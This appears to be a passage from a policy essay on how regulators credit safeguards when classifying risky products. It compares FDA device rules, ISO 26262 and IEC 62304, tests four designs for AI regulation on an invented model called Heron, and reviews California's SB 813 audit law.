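Companies also have a fairly wide choice of comparison device. The statute bars them from relying on a device that FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. It does not explicitly bar devices that manufacturers withdrew themselves, even for safety reasons.

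The loop about evidence also partly remains. The statute lets FDA require surveillance after sale as a special control, but FDA did not do so for retinal software. The manufacturer must test the software before sale and reconsider its safety when making a significant change. None of the special controls requires the manufacturer to keep measuring accuracy in ordinary clinics, where the patients or the quality of the photographs may differ from those in the trial. General controls still require reports of some problems, but a doctor may not learn for years that the software missed a case.

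The protocol for changes has some effect. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a later version went through a new 510(k) review that ended in June 2022. But the manufacturer writes the protocol and so has considerable influence over which changes the FDA sees.

FDA has also relied on limited evidence when considering whether to lower a class. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in health regulation, reported on a proposal to move some software that helps radiologists detect abnormalities to a lighter class. FDA supported the proposal partly by noting that it had found only three recalls, none in the most serious category, and one incident report. The software may have been safe, or radiologists may have missed tumours without anyone tracing the mistakes to the software. Few reports are weak evidence of safety when a product's failures are hard to notice, though this does not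 prove that FDA was wrong.

### How carmakers rate a hazard

Carmakers use a different method for electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part of ISO 26262, assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding), determines which of the standard's requirements apply. ISO 26262 is an industry standard, not a law, but a carmaker may have to follow it to satisfy customers or defend itself in court.

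Engineers rate a hazard on three scales:

- Severity, from 1 to 3, is how badly the failure could injure people.
- Exposure, from 1 to 4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. It is not the probability that the part will fail.
- Controllability, from 1 to 3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. A 3 means that they would probably struggle to do so.

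The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding them gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. (Each scale also has a zero, which removes the need for an ASIL.)

The team must rate the hazard as if the system, which the standard calls the "item", had no safety mechanisms of its own, whether planned or already present in earlier versions. The European Commission's guidelines similarly exclude existing and planned mitigations from the classification of AI models.

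The order of the work supports this rule. In a presentation on the process, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, puts risk assessment and the choice of an ASIL before the design of fault detection. A study for the agency, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, shows how much design work follows. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) analysed hazards such as unintended deceleration in an ordinary braking system, derived eight safety goals, and then derived 198 detailed requirements for meeting them.

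### A car that brakes by itself

Suppose a fault in an electronic braking system makes a car brake hard on a busy motorway. Its driver cannot release the brakes, and the driver behind may not be able to stop. The engineers plan to add a monitor inside the system that detects a false braking command and cancels it within a tenth of a second. If the monitor works, the car would jolt but probably cause no serious injury. The ratings below are invented.

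| How the team rates the hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor, as the standard requires | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| With credit for the monitor | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | Ordinary quality management |

If the team could use the second row, the standard would no longer require it to prevent this hazard. The team could then leave out the monitor, and the hazard would warrant ASIL D again.

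The result would be nearly as bad if the team kept the monitor. In the second row, the team assumes that the monitor almost always works, but it would only have to build the monitor to ordinary quality standards. The stricter methods that would justify the assumption apply at ASIL D, which the team avoided by making the assumption.

ISO 26262 allows internal safeguards to lower the rating of individual requirements later in the design. If two independent parts can each prevent unintended braking, the team may split one ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements, one for each part. Both are labeled "ASIL B(D)" to show that the original hazard is still rated D. The reduction is justified only if no single fault, such as the loss of a shared power supply, can disable both parts.

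### Measures outside the system

A safeguard outside the item can lower the original rating if it is available when needed and sufficiently independent of the item. Suppose the car already has a separate valve, with its own sensors and power supply, that prevents the electronic system from braking at full force. The team might then rate severity and controllability at 2 each, which gives a total of 8 and a level of ASIL B. The valve was not there to meet the braking system's ASIL D requirements, so lowering the level does not remove the reason for having it.

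Schrade applies similar reasoning to electromechanical brakes, which use electric motors instead of hydraulic fluid. In his analysis, these brakes must guarantee at least gentle braking at ASIL D. The requirements on them can be lower if the car has another way to slow down, such as a suitable parking brake or an electric drivetrain that recovers energy as it slows the car. This depends on the alternative being available, and a drivetrain may be unable to recover much energy when the battery is full.

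The rule depends on where the team draws the boundary of the item. Becker and colleagues included electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, in their braking system, so it would count as internal. A team studying only the steering could treat the same feature as external. This can be reasonable, but it also lets a company earn credit for a monitor by describing it as a separate system. The independence requirement limits this if somebody checks the wiring and software as well as the diagram.

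An external measure can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the rating. A guideline to the standard (ISO, 2018) gives examples of external measures that depend on the vehicle. If a supplier sold the braking system above to a second carmaker whose cars lacked the valve, the ASIL B rating would be wrong for those cars. The supplier would have to tell the carmaker that the rating relied on the valve, and the carmaker would have to act on the warning.

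The ratings require judgment. If one team rates controllability 3 and another rates it 2, the same hazard falls from ASIL D to C. NHTSA used the results of a study of electric vehicles to look for improvements to the standard's risk assessment, according to the study's abstract, so the agency evidently did not regard the method as finished. ISO has since marked this part of the standard for revision.

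The standard also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and leaves out the system's normal performance. If an automatic braking system mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian because its designers trained it on too few shadows, every component may be working as intended, and even a careful ASIL rating would not address the danger.

### Medical software and external controls

IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, uses a similar rule. It puts software in class C if a failure could cause death or serious injury, class B if it could cause only a lesser injury, and class A if it could not create an unacceptable risk. The developer must assume that the software will fail, but may count risk controls outside the software when choosing the class.

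For example, an infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein, and a software error could make it deliver a fatal dose. If nothing outside the software prevents this, the software is in class C. If a mechanical valve keeps the flow at a safe rate whatever the software does, the software may be in class A, and its developer can omit steps such as a detailed design for every unit of code. A dose limit written into the same software would not lower the class, because the error might disable the limit too.

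The manufacturer could still remove the valve in a later redesign to save money. It would then have to reclassify the software, and might find that it had no detailed design for code that could now kill someone. Medical device law should require it to consider this before the change, but IEC 62304's lower class would not itself keep the valve in place.

External controls can include a second, independent software system or a medical procedure, such as a nurse checking the dose. The procedure is the least secure of these controls because the manufacturer relies on a hospital it does not run. A busy nurse may approve the pump's dose without checking it, just as a recruiter may approve a ranking without reading the applications.

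### The same product under both methods

FDA's classes and IEC 62304 can both apply to the same software. AEYE-DS, another program for detecting diabetic eye disease, belongs to the same class II device type as IDx-DR, and Innolitics lists IEC 62304 among the standards it used.

Suppose the developer of such a program adds a check that rejects blurred photographs. Under IEC 62304, the check could not lower the software's safety class, because it is part of the software. FDA could give credit for the check by making it a special control, but every similar product would then need one. FDA's method therefore gives companies more reason to improve the safeguards inside their products, but it works only if the regulator can describe the safeguard precisely and find out when it is missing. ISO 26262 and IEC 62304 need less enforcement to avoid the circularity, because they never stop requiring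 a safeguard because it works. However, under ISO 26262, a carmaker with an excellent internal monitor starts with the same ASIL as one with no monitor.

Neither method works well for safeguards that depend on other people. When FDA decided that IDx-DR's benefits outweighed its risks, it took into account that doctors would recommend further screening, which might catch the cases the software missed. Under IEC 62304, the same advice could count as an external control. FDA required the manufacturer to put a warning about follow-up care on the label, but the special controls do not require doctors to pass it on or patients to return.

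## Four ways to credit safeguards in AI regulation, tested

A regulator can reward an AI company's safeguards without ending the company's duty to keep them. At least four designs attempt this.

- Graded duties: capability alone decides a model's class, and the provider's safeguards affect only what else it must do within that class.
- Conditional class: a provider with good safeguards moves its model to a lighter class, but the safeguards become binding conditions. Synthetic minor sources and medical devices with special controls work this way.
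- Outside credit: the regulator counts only safeguards that the provider has no duty to supply, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order. The car industry's safety standard treats measures outside a braking system similarly.
- Oversight relief: the provider keeps every safeguard but does less testing or reporting, as under the "similarly safe or safer" rule in the EU's Code of Practice.

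Four questions show how well each design works: whether the safeguard stays legally required, who verifies it, what happens when the model or the safeguard changes, and whether the regulator keeps receiving evidence.

### The case for counting residual risk

The public faces only the risk that remains after safeguards, so a law that ignores this risk can burden companies for little benefit. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) argues more broadly that the AI Act often sorts AI by fixed categories, even though it is supposed to set stricter rules for higher risks. Because the Act lists high-risk uses in advance, a harmless system on the list must qualify for an exemption, while a risky system just outside the list has almost no duties.

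Ebers also objects to the compute threshold for general-purpose models. He argues that risk depends on a model's architecture, training and uses as well as on compute, and that France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the line. (An industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, supported his research.)

These are good reasons to measure danger better, but they don't justify exempting a model because of its filters, and Ebers doesn't propose that. He wants the European Commission to replace or supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks based on real-world evidence. He also wants codes of practice to specify which systemic risks providers must address.

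Two of his other arguments count against an exemption for filters. He thinks providers cannot foresee and assess the concrete risks of a model with so many uses. If so, they also cannot reliably estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. He also wants companies and regulators to monitor AI systems throughout their life cycle and correct mistaken classifications, which would be difficult if an exemption ended the reports.

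His argument is stronger for software that follows fixed rules. The Act's high-risk requirements can apply to such software as they do to machine learning, even though the software's behaviour is easier to predict. Putting it in a lighter class would not be circular, because a provider can't switch off predictability the way it can switch off a filter.

Koessler and colleagues show how a regulator could use risk estimates without letting safeguards change a model's class. The regulator decides how much risk is acceptable and maps how a model could contribute to harm. It then works out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit without safeguards, and requires safeguards for any model that has those capabilities.

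Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a mass poisoning. It estimates that a model able to correct a novice's laboratory mistakes would add 1 in 1,000 without safeguards. Any model with that ability then goes into the strict class, and its provider must cut the risk by 90%. Good filters help the provider reach 90%, but they don't change the model's class, which depends on what it can do without them.

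Koessler and colleagues would let such estimates inform capability thresholds but not determine them. Past incidents provide little data, and nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

They also warn that thresholds that ignore the likelihood of harm may be too strict, because attackers may not have access to a model or society may have improved its defences. A regulator should treat these two reasons differently. Restricted access is a safeguard the provider controls, so a threshold that assumed it would again count a safeguard when classifying the model. Outside credit can count society's defences because no single provider controls them.

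### One model under four designs

Heron is an invented model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. Its provider offers only hosted access, so customers send requests to the provider's servers and never receive the weights. The provider also filters the model's outputs and protects the weights against theft.

As in the earlier example, Heron's risk is 100 before safeguards and 20 with them running. The strict class starts above 40, and providers in it must reduce the risk to 20. Suppose that checks by DNA-synthesis companies would lower Heron's risk from 100 to 70 before the provider did anything. The table shows one plausible version of each design.

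| | Graded duties | Conditional class | Outside credit | Oversight relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's class | Strict | Lighter | Strict | Strict |
| Safeguards against misuse | Cut risk from 100 to 20 by any suitable means | Run the filters named in the conditions | Cut risk from 70 to 20 by any suitable means | Cut risk from 100 to 20 by any suitable means |
| Weights | Protect them | Protect them and never release them | Protect them | Protect them |
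| Testing | Full internal and outside testing | Tests named in the conditions | Full internal and outside testing | Full internal testing, less outside testing |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, as a condition | Yes | Yes |

### Graded duties: good safeguards can replace others

Under graded duties, Heron's provider gets credit for its filters because they spare it other measures. The filters reduce the risk to 20, so as long as they work, the provider does not also have to vet every customer. A rival whose filters reduced the risk only to 35 would have to add vetting or something equally effective.

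Heron's provider must keep enough safeguards to stay at 20, and must reassess the risk before it changes them. The regulator keeps receiving evidence because the oversight duties come with the class. Verification is harder. Koessler and colleagues point out that a rule based on risk lets companies find cheaper or better safeguards, but requires much more effort and expertise from the regulator, which may have to estimate the risk itself.

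Teichmann proposes a similar approach for high-risk AI systems, in which the requirements for data, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity would vary with the severity and uncertainty of the risk. The intended use would still decide a system's risk class, so the proposal avoids the circularity. Compliance would be difficult to verify for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy, because the Act sets no figure for how much of either is acceptable.

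One objection to graded duties is that they give a provider little reason to go below 20. Safety law in other industries deals with this by setting two limits. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, a company must usually make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

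If the lower limit for Heron were 5, its provider would have to install a filter that cut the risk from 20 to 12, unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. Critics call this rule vague and say it leads to excessive caution. The rule also forces providers to improve without rewarding them for it.

A regulator could reward a provider for safer models by letting it serve more customers. If Heron's risk grew in proportion to its number of customers, a provider that halved the risk per customer could serve twice as many and keep the total risk at 20. If the filters weakened, it would have to turn customers away again. The provider would therefore have a commercial reason to exceed the minimum, and Heron would stay in the same class throughout.

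### Conditional class: how much the conditions leave out

To enter the lighter class, Heron's provider would accept an order to run the filters, keep the weights on its own servers, pass a monthly test, report incidents and ask permission before changing any of this. The safeguards would stay legally required. The regulator or an approved tester would verify them and receive the evidence the conditions specified.

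The main danger is that the conditions go out of date. If the monthly test used the same 1,000 attacks for a year, Heron's filters might still pass while newer attacks had raised the real risk to 50. Heron would then belong in the strict class again, even though its provider had met every condition.

The regulator could let testers invent new attacks, make the order expire after a year, and require the provider to watch for unfamiliar kinds of misuse. But each addition makes the lighter class more like the strict one, which supports the objection that a conditional class only renames the original duties.

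The objection is right about the safeguards, but this is by design. In the earlier example, filters cost the provider 5 a month and oversight cost 3. A circular exemption would eventually save it all 8, but a conditional class can save it only part of the 3, so it gives a company no way to stop paying for filters.

Whether the provider saves anything else depends on which of the old duties the conditions leave out. If Heron's provider no longer had to search for every possible systemic risk or write a full report on each new version, it would save staff and time. If the conditions kept all the old duties, only the name of the class would change. The new name might still please customers or insurers, but it could mislead them into thinking the model itself had become less dangerous.

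A conditional class suits some safeguards better than others. Hosted access is a good condition because an inspector can check it easily and new attack prompts cannot make it obsolete. Filters need so much continuing scrutiny that a lighter class may spare the provider very little work. The EU can already enforce such conditions through Article 93 of the AI Act, which applies when the provider of a model in the strict class offers to mitigate a systemic risk during talks with the Commission. The Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action, but the model stays in the strict class.

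### Outside credit: DNA screening

Someone who used an AI model to design a pathogen might still have to order DNA from a manufacturer, which can check whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the buyer has a good reason to want it. If the law required all DNA manufacturers to make these checks, some attacks would fail even if the attacker had Heron's help.

With screening in place, Heron's risk is 70 before its own safeguards, so the provider has to remove a slightly smaller share of it, 71% instead of 80%. The provider cannot abolish the screening after benefiting from it, because a separate law requires other companies to do it.

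The EU already uses this reasoning for whole categories of AI. Ebers notes that when the Commission considers changing the list of high-risk uses, it must take into account whether existing EU law can prevent or substantially reduce the risks. It can do this without estimating how good any particular provider's safeguards are.

Outside credit is justified only if the safeguard is independent of the model. If Heron could help a buyer disguise a dangerous sequence, DNA screening would be weakest against the people who used Heron. A regulator would need to test for this before lowering its estimate to 70. It should also apply the credit only to biological risk, since screening DNA doesn't stop cyberattacks.

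This design complicates verification and evidence. Heron's provider cannot inspect a DNA company, so another regulator would have to do it and share the results. If that regulator found that many attackers were buying machines to make DNA themselves, Heron's risk might return to 100 even though its provider had changed nothing. The provider would then need notice and time to strengthen its filters.

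Suppose better outside defences brought Heron's risk down to 35. Heron would leave the strict class, and its provider could lawfully drop the filters. This would not be circular, because the figure of 35 did not depend on the filters. But the provider might also stop testing and reporting, and the regulator could then miss a new use of Heron that the outside defences did not cover.

Outside credit also gives providers no reason to improve, because a company with poor filters receives as much credit as one with excellent filters. It is still useful because it makes the regulator's estimate of the danger more accurate.

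A provider might also argue that rivals will soon offer the same dangerous help, so Heron adds little to the risk. A regulator should be wary of this argument. Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk estimates took competitors' future systems into account, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### Oversight relief: fewer checks on the same safeguards

Under oversight relief, Heron stays in the strict class, and its provider must keep the filters and protect the weights. The provider saves money only on producing evidence. Because the provider has less work and the class keeps its name, the objection that oversight relief merely renames the original duties is mistaken. A company that releases several similar models a year could avoid weeks of delay by needing fewer outside evaluations.

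However, the work that is no longer required may be useful. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of systemic risk. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement across those four risks for some of the measures.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
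|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The experts therefore rated several oversight measures at least as highly as filters, although oversight reduces risk only indirectly. A regulator that waived outside audits for developers with good filters might lose as much safety as it gained. The survey measured opinion, and it dates from 2024. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that it assumed competent regulators would oversee every measure, and only 7.9% of the experts came from industry. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that the law could drop oversight without losing safety.

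The safest relief would remove duplicated work. Heron's provider might refer to an earlier report instead of repeating it for a nearly identical version, but it should still report every incident. The regulator could also require outside tests of one in four versions, chosen at random, instead of every version. The provider would pay for about a quarter as many tests, but it would have a reason to keep every version safe because it would not know which ones would be tested.

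### What happens when the safeguards go

Suppose Heron's provider withdraws the filters. In a separate case, it keeps them on its own service but releases the weights, so anyone can run a copy without the filters.

| Design | Heron's duties after the filters go | Heron's duties after the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Graded duties | The same as before. The provider is in breach until it restores the filters or reaches 20 another way | The same as before, but the provider can no longer meet the duty to reach 20 |
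| Conditional class | All the strict class's duties, plus a penalty for breaking the conditions | All the strict class's duties and a penalty, but the provider cannot recall the copies |
| Outside credit | The same as before. The provider is in breach, with a risk of 70 | The same as before, but the provider cannot get below 70 |
| Oversight relief | The same safeguard duties, and full outside testing again | The same, but the provider cannot see how people use the copies |

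All four designs make both actions unlawful, unlike a circular exemption.

The two cases need different rules about timing. An engineer can turn a filter back on in minutes, so prompt notification and a large fine may be enough. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can retrieve them, and the duty to protect them from theft achieves nothing. Under any of these designs, the provider should need approval before it releases the weights. It might get approval if it had built safeguards into the weights and could show that the risk would stay at 20 even after attackers tried to remove those safeguards.

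DNA screening is the only safeguard in the example that still works when someone uses a downloaded copy of the model. This is a strong argument for outside defences, even though they give AI companies no reason to improve their own safeguards.

### California: credit for an audit in court

The April 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have given AI developers some protection in court for having their safeguards checked, without changing a model's class. As the law firm Pillsbury describes it, private bodies would have certified developers, audited how they handled risks and withdrawn certification from those that broke the rules. A certified developer would have had an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless it had caused the harm by intentional misconduct. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if everything the victim alleges is true.

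That version came close to the circular exemption. The threat of damages is one reason companies keep safeguards, and the bill would have removed much of that threat for companies that had them. The public would then have relied on the private body to notice a lapse quickly. If a developer's filters failed in March but it kept its certificate until June, a person injured in May might have had no remedy.

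The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, were among the opponents of an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers much less. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, California will approve "independent verification organizations" to audit AI models, but no company has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a company that ignored the weaknesses it revealed.

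The final law doesn't require Heron's filters, but it creates no circular exemption because it doesn't excuse their absence. If the provider passed an audit in January, removed the filters in March and was sued over an injury in June, a court could consider both the audit and the removal. Under the defence in the 2025 bill, the audit certificate might have decided the case in the provider's favour.

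The rules for auditors are fairly strict. The audited company may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, according to Mondaq. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

The law does less to ensure that the state keeps receiving evidence. Approved organisations must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but GovBuddy's text does not require them to include results for individual models. AB 1405 requires audit reports to cover deficiencies and how to fix them, and auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years. A court could therefore learn after an accident that Heron's filters had been failing, even though the regulator might never have known.

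On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency in charge to advise him by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures. Mondaq reports that these include placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies to check their safety frameworks and risk assessments. Such checks could provide much of the missing evidence, but they would add a new oversight duty rather than reward good safeguards.
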